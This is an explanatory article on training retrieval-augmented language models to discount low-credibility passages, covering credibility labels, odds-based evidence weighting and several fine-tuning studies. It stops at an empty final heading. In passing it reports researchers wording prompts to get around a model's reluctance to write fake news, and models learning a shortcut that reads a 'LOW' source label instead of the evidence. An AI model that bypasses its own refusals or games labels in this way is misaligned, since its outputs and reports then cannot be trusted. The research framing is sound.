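# Fine-tuning language models to discount low-credibility context

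## What does it mean to train a model to discount low-credibility context?

Fine-tuning a language model to discount low-credibility context means training it further so that unreliable documents have less influence on its answers. It is used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its input. Search systems return unreliable documents along with reliable ones, and a model that treats them alike can repeat errors from the unreliable ones. In the simplest version, each document has a label such as "high credibility" or "low credibility", and the model trains on examples whose correct answer follows the documents labeled high.

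RAG exists because a model's knowledge stops when its training stops, and has gaps before that. A search system finds the documents in a large collection that most closely match a question, and the model writes an answer from the question and those documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, write this as *y* = LM([*x*, *D*]), where *x* is the question, *D* the set of retrieved documents and *y* the answer. A retrieved document, or part of one, is usually called a passage. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, note that ChatGPT, Claude and Google Search all include this kind of retrieval.

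That formula does not account for quality. The standard design treats every retrieved document as equally valid, whatever its origin. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) opens with this complaint. Better citation does not solve the problem. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented references as a fading difficulty and focuses on the need for sources worth citing, which remains as models improve, even if their citations are flawless. An operator can restrict the search to a vetted collection, but then some questions will go unanswered. The open web has something on almost everything, but the quality is very uneven.

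Researchers call disagreement between passages a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between a passage and what the model learned in training, between one passage and another, and within the model's learned knowledge, so that it answers rewordings of the same question differently. Discounting mostly concerns disagreement between passages, though what the model learned in training also matters.

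### Irrelevant, outdated and false passages

Suppose someone asks who directs the fictional Corran Museum. A search might return an article about another museum, a ten-year-old article that names a former director, and a page that names someone who never held the job. A careful reader would handle each differently, though people often call them all "noise".

The article about the other museum may be accurate, but it is irrelevant to this question, so the reader can set it aside without thinking less of its publisher. The ten-year-old article was true when it appeared and still carries some information, since directors sometimes stay for a decade. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013), which deals with sensor readings that arrive over time, similarly treats old information as something that may lose value but is often worth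 keeping. How quickly it loses value depends on the question (the date of the museum's founding will not change). The false page was never right, and its relevance makes it more harmful, because a fabrication on exactly the right topic will rank high in the search.

Models also handle some of these faults better than others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested several models on separate sets of conflicts. When the conflict came from outdated information, GPT-5 answered 68.0% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. When it came from misinformation, GPT-5 scored 61.5% and Gemini only 38.6%. The two sets draw partly on different source material, so these drops alone are weak evidence that misinformation is harder to handle. But the models were nearly level on outdated passages and 23 points apart on false ones,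 so the two sets probably don't test a single skill.

Passages can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, where one passage gives the basketball player's and another gives the professor's. A good answer reports both years, and discounting either passage would be a mistake.

A credibility label on a passage indicates how far to trust it, commonly as high, medium or low. Pan and colleagues combine all three faults into one label. They start from relevance, lower the level if the passage is too old for the question, and then take the lower of that level and the source's own level. A single label is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a "low" passage is off topic, stale or fabricated.

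### Why training comes into it

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that models at the time relied on a passage's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs that people care about, such as scientific references. If passages are labelled with their credibility, the model doesn't have to judge it from the text. But Pan and colleagues found that existing models made poor use of labels that were only included in the prompt, so they developed credibility-aware generation (CAG), which fine-tunes a model on labelled passages.

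Fine-tuning comes in two forms here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer pairs each input (a question plus labelled passages) with the output the model should produce, and adjusts the model to make that output more probable, word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method includes an instruction to weigh evidence, so the model may learn any habit that helps it match the target text in SFT or score well in RL.

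### What an ideal reader would conclude

Suppose a search for the director of the Corran Museum returns three passages. The museum's annual report, labelled high credibility, names Finch (answer A). Two travel blogs, both labelled low credibility, name Hale (answer B). There are no other candidates, and the reader initially favours neither. A simple vote gives Hale, two to one.

An ideal reader needs to know how often each source is right. Suppose the report is right with probability 0.9 and each blog with probability 0.55. A source that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). The report multiplies the odds for Finch by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each blog multiplies the odds for Hale by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The combined odds are 9/(1.22 × 1.22), or about 6.0 to 1 for Finch, which is a probability of 0.86.

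Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that the best way to combine independent experts' answers to a two-way question is a vote in which each expert has the weight log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The report has a weight of 2.20 and each blog has a weight of 0.20, so it would take eleven independent blogs to outweigh the report slightly.

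It matters that the sources are independent. If the second blog copied the first, it adds nothing, and the odds for Finch rise to 9/1.22, about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. That is a small change, but copying can do far more damage. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe five databases that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copy from a third, inaccurate one, and a majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Outdated passages raise a similar problem without copying, since two old articles will name the same former director because both were once correct.

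Language models are easily misled by how evidence is divided. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence from one source, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting the evidence raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, though it added no information.

The number of possible answers changes the calculation too. When there are *n* wrong answers and errors are spread evenly among them, Dong and colleagues multiply by *nr*/(1 − *r*), a weighting that *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) restates for combining language models. If the museum had four possible directors, the report would count for 27 and each blog for 3.67, because two independent blogs are less likely to give the same wrong name by chance. Finch's probability falls to 0.64 if the blogs are independent,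 but is 0.83 if one copied the other. So whether the low-credibility passages are independent matters much more when there are more possible answers.

The conclusion also depends on what the reader already believes. If training had left a model at 4 to 1 in favour of Hale, the same three passages would bring it only to 1.5 to 1 in favour of Finch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) proves a related result, assuming that the reader's way of using a source stays fixed. How reliable a source must be to be worth consulting depends on how competent the reader already is, and a rule based on the source alone can be beaten whenever that competence varies enough across questions, so no single weight for "low" is right everywhere.

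### Discounting, ignoring and inverting

Discounting a passage means giving it less influence, but still some, because it is less credible. *Information correction and fusion using belief functions* (Pichon, 2019) distinguishes this from ignoring a source and from inverting what it says. It makes sense to ignore a broken watch because it is no guide to the time. A source that reliably says the opposite of what it knows is very useful, and it makes sense to invert its claims. Discounting suits a source that may or may not be informative. For example, a blog that is right 55% of the time on questions with two possible answers is like one that knows the answer 10% of the time and flips a coin otherwise.

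The three treatments correspond to different values of *r* in the odds calculation. A source's support raises the odds of its answer when *r* is above 0.5, leaves them unchanged at 0.5, and lowers them below 0.5. The table below applies each treatment to the invented example, assuming the two blogs are independent. The last column shows the results if the search had never found the annual report.

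| Treatment of the blogs | *r* for each blog | Odds for Finch | Probability of Finch | Probability of Finch, blogs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting them like the report | 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Discounting | 0.55 | 6.0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Ignoring | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Inverting | 0.3 | 49 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Models that discount, ignore or invert the two weak sources all answer Finch when the report is present, so counting correct short answers cannot distinguish them on questions like this one. Without the report, the discounting model leans towards Hale, the ignoring model favours neither candidate, and the inverting model answers Finch because the weak sources named Hale.

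Small models without special training fall far short of the ideal curve. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two models of roughly two billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-option questions with a suggested answer from a predictor of stated accuracy. A predictor with 25% accuracy is guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect, and a suggestion from a less accurate predictor should make the model less likely to choose that answer. Yet both models became more likely to choose the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by only about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models could move away from an answer when the prompt explicitly labelled it wrong, so they seem to have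 trouble turning a stated accuracy into a weight. Whether much larger models have the same problem is an open question, since Guo and colleagues tested only small models because the experiment needed hundreds of samples per question.

### Three things a trained model might have learned

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "Finch", as intended. It may have learned to weigh evidence. If so, it uses the label as one clue to how likely a passage is to be right, and combines it with the number of separate sources, their dates, their content and its own prior knowledge. It would switch to Hale if eleven independent blogs named Hale. It would also have had to learn how reliable low-labelled passages are, and it could learn this only from the training data, because the label doesn't include a number. If low-labelled passages in that data are never right, the model would learn to ignore them, or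 even to treat their claims as false.

The model may instead have learned to obey the label, finding the passage marked high and repeating its answer. Such a model would still name Finch if eleven hundred blogs disagreed instead of eleven. If the high-labelled passage in the training data always holds the correct answer, this habit is always right, and nothing in the training pushes the model to learn anything subtler. Guo and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on an artificial task. They rewarded it for agreeing with suggestions from two sources, one informative and one worthless, and it ended up deferring substantially to the worthless source too.

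Swapping the labels while leaving the text alone would not distinguish such a model from one that weighs evidence, because both would switch to Hale. If labels are the evidence-weighing model's only guide to reliability, two passages at 0.9 against one at 0.55 give odds of about 66 to 1 for Hale. Telling the two models apart requires cases in which the label and the rest of the evidence support different answers.

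The remaining possibility is that the model has learned to spot synthetic text. Researchers need many false passages and usually create them. Wang and colleagues took real documents and replaced the correct name or date with a plausible wrong one. Yang and colleagues object that such replacements leave the surrounding text unchanged and produce shallow contradictions. For their misinformation test, Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Qwen write fake news stories and tweets, labelled all of them low, and labelled articles from reputable news sites high. The false passages were therefore also the machine-written ones and the ones labelled low, so a model could score well by noticing any one of these features. A model that relied on the prose style would still name Finch after a label swap, as long as the blogs read like machine writing, but it would have no way to recognise a false report written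 by a person.

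## How is the training data made, and what is the model trained to do?

Pan and colleagues built the training data for CAG from existing datasets. They labeled each passage for credibility, had GPT-3.5 write an explanation to replace each short answer, and fine-tuned three open models on the result. The training labels measure only how closely a passage matches the question. Dates and sources affect only the test labels.

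### The source datasets

Seven datasets supply the examples.

| Dataset | What it contains | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations between people and ChatGPT | 3,426 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need more than one passage | 5,287 |
| ELI5 | Questions that need a long answer | 2,000 |
| QAMPARI | Questions with many correct answers | 1,000 |
| WikiQA | Questions about Wikipedia text | 1,040 |
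| NewsQA | Questions about news articles | 2,135 |
| PubmedQA | Questions about medical research | 12,552 |
| Total | | 27,440 |

The counts come from the paper's appendix and don't match its main text, which gives a total of about 15,000. Without PubmedQA they add up to 14,888, so the PubmedQA examples may have been dropped from the final mixture, or the row may be a mistake. If PubmedQA was included, 46% of the examples are questions about medical research; if it wasn't, HotpotQA is the largest part, at a little over a third.

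HotpotQA also supplies one of the test sets, though with different questions. Each question in that set has ten passages, eight of which are distractors.

### How a passage gets its label

Pan and colleagues use the documents both whole and split into single sentences, so that the models train on labels for long and short pieces of text. A search model called SPLADE then scores how well each piece matches the question. SPLADE turns a text into a list of weighted words, including related words that the text doesn't contain, and the score rises when the same words have weight in the lists for the question and the piece. A passage about the "head" of a museum can therefore match a question about its "director".

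Pan and colleagues then divided the scores into three levels (high, medium and low) in two ways. One puts an equal number of passages in each level, and the other divides the range of scores into three equal intervals. The two methods can place the same passage in different levels. For example, if six passages have scores of 20, 19, 18, 10, 6 and 2, the passage at 18 is medium with equal numbers, because the top level holds only two passages. With equal intervals it is high, because the top level includes every score above 14.

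Either way, the levels are relative. If the cutoffs are set separately for each question's passages, as in this example, at least one passage will always be rated low, even when all six are good.

Relevance also has little to do with truth. In the Corran Museum search, SPLADE would probably give a low score to the article about another museum, which is reasonable. But it would probably give a high score to the ten-year-old article that names a former director, because it compares words and has no rule about dates. The page that names someone who never held the job would also score high, so the training rule would give the best label to the most dangerous of the three passages.

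This failure may not come up much during training, because the recipe doesn't add false passages to the datasets. The passages marked low are probably mostly accurate text about something else. Learning to ignore them is useful, but easier than learning to disbelieve a passage that gives a conflicting answer. The prompt that Pan and colleagues used in testing describes the labels as a sign of both relevance and accuracy, although the training labels only carry information about relevance.

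### What the model learns to write

Pan and colleagues made the target text by giving GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the correct answer, and asking it to explain the answer in terms of the passages and their credibility. The explanations follow a rough template, starting with the key sentence from the high-credibility passage and what it suggests, then commenting on the medium- and low-credibility passages, and ending with the answer. For the museum question, the explanation would start with the annual report that names Finch, then mention that two low-credibility blogs name Hale, and end with the answer that the director is Finch.

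GPT-3.5 already had the answer when it wrote the explanations, so it didn't have to work out which passage to trust. This was deliberate, since models at the time handled credibility poorly, and it helps keep wrong answers out of the training data. But it also means that GPT-3.5 reasoned backwards from the answer. An explanation might say a blog was set aside for its low credibility, when GPT-3.5 really set it aside because it didn't match the answer. It isn't obvious from the recipe whether such explanations make better training targets than bare answers.

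The model's input has the form

*I* = [*x*, (*c*₁, *d*₁), (*c*₂, *d*₂), …, (*c*ₘ, *d*ₘ)]

where *x* is the question, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the *m* passages, and *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are their labels. The brackets only mean that everything goes into one long text. In the published examples, each passage follows a phrase such as "High credibility of text:". The label is therefore just a few more words for the model to read, with no special channel of its own.

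Training then minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the target text. Written out, it is

*L*(θ) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *I*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *I*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *I*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the *n* tokens (words or parts of words) of the explanation, θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and *p* is the probability that a model with those weights gives to the next token, given the input and the explanation's earlier tokens. If an explanation had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.43.

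This is the standard loss for SFT. It has no term for credibility, and the token "Finch" counts as much as the token "document". At every step, the model is conditioned on the earlier part of the correct explanation. That text usually makes the final answer clear before the model has to predict it, so the hard part is near the beginning, where the key sentence appears. Since the template starts with the high-credibility passage, a model can probably reduce its loss a good deal by learning to begin with whichever passage is marked high.

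Pan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B this way (7B means 7 billion parameters). Each model went through the data three times with a learning rate of 1e-5, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. All three models date from 2023, so they are a weak guide to how much of this a current model would still need to learn.

### Dates and sources in the test labels

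The labels for the tests come from a fuller formula:

Cred = min(max(*R* − floor(*T*/threshold), 1), *S*)

*R* is the relevance level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). *T* is the time between the passage's publication and the question, and the threshold is the time it takes a passage to lose one level. "Floor" rounds down to a whole number, and "max" keeps the level from falling below 1. *S* is the reliability of the source, also from 1 to 3, and "min" takes the lower of *S* and the age-adjusted relevance level.

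For example, a highly relevant passage might be 70 days old when the threshold is 30 days. Dividing 70 by 30 gives 2.33, which rounds down to 2, and 3 − 2 = 1, so the passage falls to low even if its source is excellent. The table shows some other cases with the same threshold.

| Passage | *R* | *T* in days | *S* | Level after the date | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, recent, good source | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | High |
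| Relevant, older, good source | 3 | 45 | 3 | 2 | Medium |
| Relevant, old, good source | 3 | 70 | 3 | 1 | Low |
| Relevant, recent, bad source | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | Low |
| Off topic, recent, good source | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Low |

With a threshold of a year, the 70-day-old passage would keep its high credibility label. Pan and colleagues had a language model choose the threshold, which makes some sense because a storm warning goes out of date much faster than a museum's annual report. But the label then depends partly on that model's guess about how fast the facts change.

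One test question is which food product a company had recently recalled in a quantity of over 30,000 pounds. Two November 2023 reports about Tyson's chicken nuggets are labeled high, and three 2019 articles about other recalls are labeled low. The older recalls did happen, but they don't answer this question.

Not every test uses the full formula. On the open-domain datasets, the labels come from relevance alone, as in training. Dates matter in EvolvingTempQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, and sources matter in NewsPollutedQA, the set with machine-written fake news. Pan and colleagues present these two datasets as situations new to the model, and the training data indeed has no labels based on time or source.

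But this makes the tests harder to interpret. In training, "low" mostly means that a passage doesn't match the question well, whereas in NewsPollutedQA it means that the passage is fabricated. A model that had only learned to favour passages marked high would handle the change without trouble. A model that had learned how often low passages are right would wrongly apply the rate from training. So good results on the new kinds of label are evidence that the learned use of credibility transfers, but they could also come from a model that simply favours passages marked high.

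### Levels or scores

Pan and colleagues use levels as labels instead of SPLADE's numeric scores because levels are easier for a model to interpret and because a small error in the score often leaves the level unchanged.

They also tried a scale from 0 to 9 instead of three levels, which lowered 12 of 16 scores and raised 4. The largest gain was 8.8 points, for LLaMA-2-7B on 2WikiMHQA, another dataset of questions that need several passages. But that model had done strangely badly with three levels, scoring 17.6% compared with 31.2% with no labels, so the finer scale may only have recovered part of that loss.

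None of the models in this test had gone through CAG training. The result is decent evidence that models without that training have more trouble using ten credibility levels than three. It doesn't settle which labels to train on, because a model trained on thousands of passages with numbered labels could learn how much to trust a passage labeled 4 or 7.

Finer labels can capture useful differences between sources. A source that is right with probability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 in the vote of independent experts, and one that is right with probability 0.99 has a weight of 4.60. A three-level scale might well label both "high", and the model would have no way to give the second twice the weight of the first. But a finer scale helps only if its numbers are accurate, and a SPLADE score of 18, for example, is not a probability.

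*TRACE* (2025) trains a model of about a billion parameters to read a text and produce a reliability score anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. No source appears in both its training and test data, so the model can't succeed by memorising which sites are good. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) generated 77 invented websites to test search agents and gave each site a credibility score either between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. These scores amount to two levels because none fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

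### Who assigns the labels

In the CAG training data, a search model produces the labels. This takes little effort and works for any dataset that has questions and passages, but it limits the information the labels can add. If the same kind of search model both fetches and labels the passages, the labels mostly repeat its ranking. The language model can also determine from the passage whether it is on topic. A label is more useful when it adds information missing from the text, such as a publisher's record of errors.

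NewsPollutedQA has unusually good labels of that kind, because Pan and colleagues commissioned the fake articles and so knew which ones they were. Outside a test, someone has to work out which documents are credible. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility through weak supervision, learning from rough automatic signals so that nobody has to annotate documents by hand. It then gives the language model the result as a low, medium or high label, or uses it to adjust the model's attention to each document.

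*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) labels the credibility of evidence by the website it comes from. The labels are based on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (a service that rates news outlets), a hand-compiled list of about 150 sites, and rules about the ending of the web address. The labels don't measure relevance, so a page from a respected site can get a high label even if it doesn't help with the question. Good and bad articles on the same site also get the same label.

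In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give the model no credibility labels and train it to write them itself. Their 943 training and validation examples contain about seven documents each. The model writes whether each document supports an answer, partially supports one or is irrelevant, and adds a source-quality label based on the document's web address. It then names the type of conflict and gives an answer or declines to. The loss is token-by-token, as in CAG, but it covers the model's judgement of the documents as well as its use of that judgement.

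The correct labels in this dataset come from a weighted vote by a panel of language models. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 question-document pairs and agreed with the panel 92% of the time on whether the document supports an answer, but they did not check the source-quality labels. Only 20 of the 943 examples involve misinformation, compared with 136 that involve outdated information, so the model is trained on very few examples of the kind of conflict where a source's reputation should matter most.

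### Whether low passages are ever right in training

How much a model learns to rely on low-credibility passages depends on how often those passages are correct in its training data. Pan and colleagues don't report this figure for CAG.

Some of the training explanations probably rely on low-scoring passages. Many HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the second may share few words with the question. If someone asks where the director of the Corran Museum was born, one passage names Finch as the director, and the other is a biography of Finch that may never mention the museum. SPLADE could easily give the biography a low score, although it contains the answer. GPT-3.5, which is given the correct answer, would then have to write an explanation that relies on the biography. QAMPARI questions should produce similar cases, since their many answers are often spread over many passages, some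 of which will fall below the top level.

Such examples would usefully teach the model not to ignore low passages altogether. Pan and colleagues argue against discarding low passages because the labels are imprecise and useful information would be lost. But in these examples the low passage only supplies missing information. It never contradicts a high passage and turns out to be right. A model could therefore learn to use low passages when nothing better is available and still follow the high passage whenever the two conflict.

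At least one passage in the test data is labeled low-credibility but happens to be right. For a question about which candidate left the US presidential race one weekend in 2023 (it was Mike Pence), Pan and colleagues asked for fake news about Nikki Haley dropping out. Some of their prompts tried to get around a model's reluctance by asking for an example of news that the user wanted to avoid. One of the resulting articles says Haley is staying in the race, which was true at the time.

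The CAG recipe doesn't set how often low passages are right. To teach a model to weigh evidence, a designer would have to choose that rate and include enough disputes in which low passages should outweigh a high one. In the museum example, where a high passage is right with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.55, it takes eleven independent low passages to outweigh one high passage, and few questions come with so many. If low passages were right 70% of the time, three would be enough. Each would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so three would multiply them by 12.7, compared with 9 for the high passage. A training set with that rate would contain plenty of cases where following the high label gives the wrong answer.

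Training data can accidentally teach a model to rely on the source label alone. Su and colleagues trained fact-checking models on 311 claims to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. For every training claim with a source labeled LOW, the correct verdict was that the evidence refutes the claim. A model could therefore get all of those claims right by looking for the word "LOW" without reading the evidence. They used a form of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model writes eight responses to each claim, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The score was based on the format, the verdict and the cited evidence. It didn't include source labels, but the shortcut could still earn reward by producing correct verdicts.

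Adding faults to training passages on purpose can create the same problem. *RbFT* (2025) describes training passages with faults that the researchers introduced, including documents that a language model rewrote to support a wrong answer. Labels for such passages would be perfect because the faults are known, but low-credibility passages that are never right are poor examples for teaching a model to discount such sources.

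### Training for something other than the label's level

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose showing the model each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with HIGH and LOW exchanged. The evidence and the correct verdict stay the same. A claim that good sources support now also appears with those sources marked LOW, so the model can no longer infer the verdict from "LOW".

This is close to the opposite of CAG. Su and colleagues want the verdict to depend only on the content of the evidence, and the labels to affect how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence, because labels can be outdated or wrong and an attacker might change them. The policy is defensible for fact-checking, and they acknowledge that others are possible. But by the standard of the ideal reader, it discards information. When two passages contradict each other and nothing in the text favours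 either, the reliability of the sources is the only basis for choosing between them, and a model that has fully learned this policy would not use it to choose an answer.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses no labels or correct answers. The training data is 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations, and each table comes from an invented newspaper or a named person. Neither table in a pair is more plausible than the other. The training aims to stop a model from changing its answer when a table appears twice, since a repeat from the same source adds no evidence.

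The target is the model's own behaviour before training. Schuster and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model and train another copy with the loss

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*U*)) + 0.8 × *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*R*))

where *f* gives the frozen copy's probabilities for the two answers, *g* gives the trained copy's, *U* is the input with each table once, and *R* is the same input with one table repeated. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Say the frozen model gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.7, and this drops to 0.4 when the other table appears twice. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so the first term is zero, and the second is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Training pushes the 0.4 back towards 0.7, while the first term discourages the model from changing its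 answer to the original input.

This method addresses whether two passages are separate pieces of evidence, a question CAG's data doesn't address directly. But it doesn't check whether the initial 0.7 was right. If the original model gave newspapers too much weight, the trained one will too.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades an agent's whole search rather than individual passages. Its training labels come from a six-layer decision tree, which covers whether the sources were independent and how the agent dealt with conflicts between them. These labels are used to train a reward model, which scores other models' work, and its scores can serve as the reward in RL. Ordinary searches seldom reach the difficult branches of the tree, so the dataset adds examples aimed at them. When a model answering from a fixed set of search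 results was trained with this reward alone, its average grade from an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The judge graded whether the model handled evidence as the tree prescribes, so the increase is weaker evidence that the answers were more often true.

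## Should the model be trained on bare answers or on written judgements of the passages?

In direct comparisons, models trained to write about the passages before answering do better than models trained on bare answers. They improve most clearly at recognising when the evidence is too weak to answer. There is less evidence that written judgements help a model pick the right side when passages contradict each other, which is the skill that matters most for discounting.

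### The missing control in CAG

We can't tell from the CAG experiments which is better, because their main comparison changes both the credibility labels and the form of the answers. Pan and colleagues trained a control model from LLaMA-2-7B on a copy of the CAG data without credibility labels and with the datasets' original answers in place of GPT-3.5's explanations. When CAG-7B, which has the same base model, beats the control, the labels, the explanations or both could be responsible. Separating their effects would take two more models, one trained on labels with bare answers and one on explanations without labels.

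With labels in both models' prompts, CAG-7B scored higher than the control on all seven test sets, by an average of 17.7 percentage points. Some of that lead probably comes from the scoring method, exact match (EM), which counts an output as correct if the right short answer appears anywhere in it. Longer outputs therefore have more chances to be correct. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that often have several right answers, CAG-7B scored 49.6% and the control scored 30.5%. But CAG-7B's outputs were about 28 times as long, and a model that writes only a few words can hardly list several answers.

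The lead was smallest on the fake news test. When half the passages were fake, the control beat CAG-7B by 48.1% to 47.3%. When three-quarters were fake, CAG-7B led by 5.9 points in the paper's main results and by about 2 in its appendix, which lists a different score for the control. So on the test closest to real misinformation, neither labels nor explanations seem to have helped this base model much.

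### Explanations without labels

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) tested explanations alone. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and asked it to pick out the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on these explanations and another on the bare answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

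| Question set | No fine-tuning | Bare answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.3 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.4 | 73.9 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| ASQA | 40.0 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 43.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 |

Training on written explanations did better than training on bare answers on every dataset, by 1.1 to 9.1 points. On PopQA and Natural Questions, training on bare answers was no better than no training. The scoring counts an output as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, which favours longer outputs. The passages came from ordinary searches of Wikipedia, so most of the unhelpful ones were probably irrelevant rather than false.

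Explanations could therefore account for part of CAG's lead, but subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much, because the base models differ and Wei and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same datasets.

Wei and colleagues' results also ease a worry about CAG, whose explanations were written by GPT-3.5 with access to the correct answer. When Wei and colleagues hid the correct answer from the model writing the explanations, the final scores dropped only slightly. Explanations made by filling in a template led to much worse scores. The template method selected passages by searching for the answer's text, and a passage can contain that text without supporting the answer.

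### Judging every document first

Mishra and colleagues have the model write a "think trace" before its final answer, starting with a judgement of each document. In the museum example, the model would write that the annual report supports an answer, note the key fact (the director is Finch) and mark the source quality as high. It would do the same for each blog, with Hale as the key fact and low source quality. It would then choose one of five conflict types (no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation) and write a short plan. After the trace, it would give an answer with citations, or a fixed refusal if the documents were insufficient.

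They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples and used another 81 to choose which version of each model to keep. They then tested each model with each of three prompts on 736 new examples, including 128 where the right response was to refuse. A 1,965-word prompt gave the whole procedure in detail, a 195-word prompt outlined it, and a 40-word prompt contained only the instruction to answer from the documents and abstain if they lacked necessary information.

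The main score, refusal F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's refusals that were justified, with recall *R*, the share of the 128 cases that it refused:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A model that always answers would make the right decision on 82.6% of the test questions, but its refusal F1 would be zero. Every model's refusal F1 was at most 0.429 before training, whichever prompt it had, and at least 0.826 afterwards. The trained models refused at least 90% of the 128 questions that should be refused and wrongly refused between 3% and 9% of the answerable ones.

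Training also improves grounding, the share of an answer's claims that are supported by a document the answer cites, when the 40-word prompt is used, but much of that gain comes from models learning to cite documents without being asked. On answerable questions that the models answered, grounding with this prompt was at most 0.11 before training and 0.86 to 0.88 afterwards. The prompt doesn't ask for citations, and a claim without a citation counts as ungrounded. With the 195-word prompt, which does ask for them, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a grounding score of 0.897 over the whole test, compared with 0.849 after training.

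Training had no consistent effect on how often the models gave the right answer. They did so more often after training in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, which could easily be due to chance.

### What the written judgement adds

Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same 862 examples with the think trace removed, leaving only the final answer or refusal as the target. The table shows the scores with the 40-word prompt. Grounding here is measured on the whole test except correct refusals, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer in the last column.

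| Model | Training target | Refusal F1 | Grounding | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No fine-tuning | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer only | 0.796 | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trace and answer | 0.934 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No fine-tuning | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer only | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trace and answer | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.686 |

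Fine-tuning on answers and refusals alone produced most of the improvement in refusal and grounding. Adding the trace brought a smaller but still substantial gain of about 14 points each in refusal F1 and grounding.

The last column is less encouraging. Llama's three scores are too close to tell apart, given a margin of error of about 0.034. Training on bare answers lowered Qwen's score by 14 points. Training on written judgements recovered about half of that loss, but it also reduced Qwen's wrong refusals from about 9% of answerable questions to 3%, which could account for most of the recovery. There is little sign here that writing judgements made either model better at choosing between competing answers.

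The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the trace. The trace models had 27 or 48 extra examples and were trained to predict the verdicts and the conflict type as separate tasks. That training might have helped even if the model never wrote a judgement before answering. Mishra and colleagues plan a control that uses the same labels without the trace, but haven't run it. The trace also makes the output about ten times as long, so each answer takes more compute to generate.

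### How little of this concerns credibility

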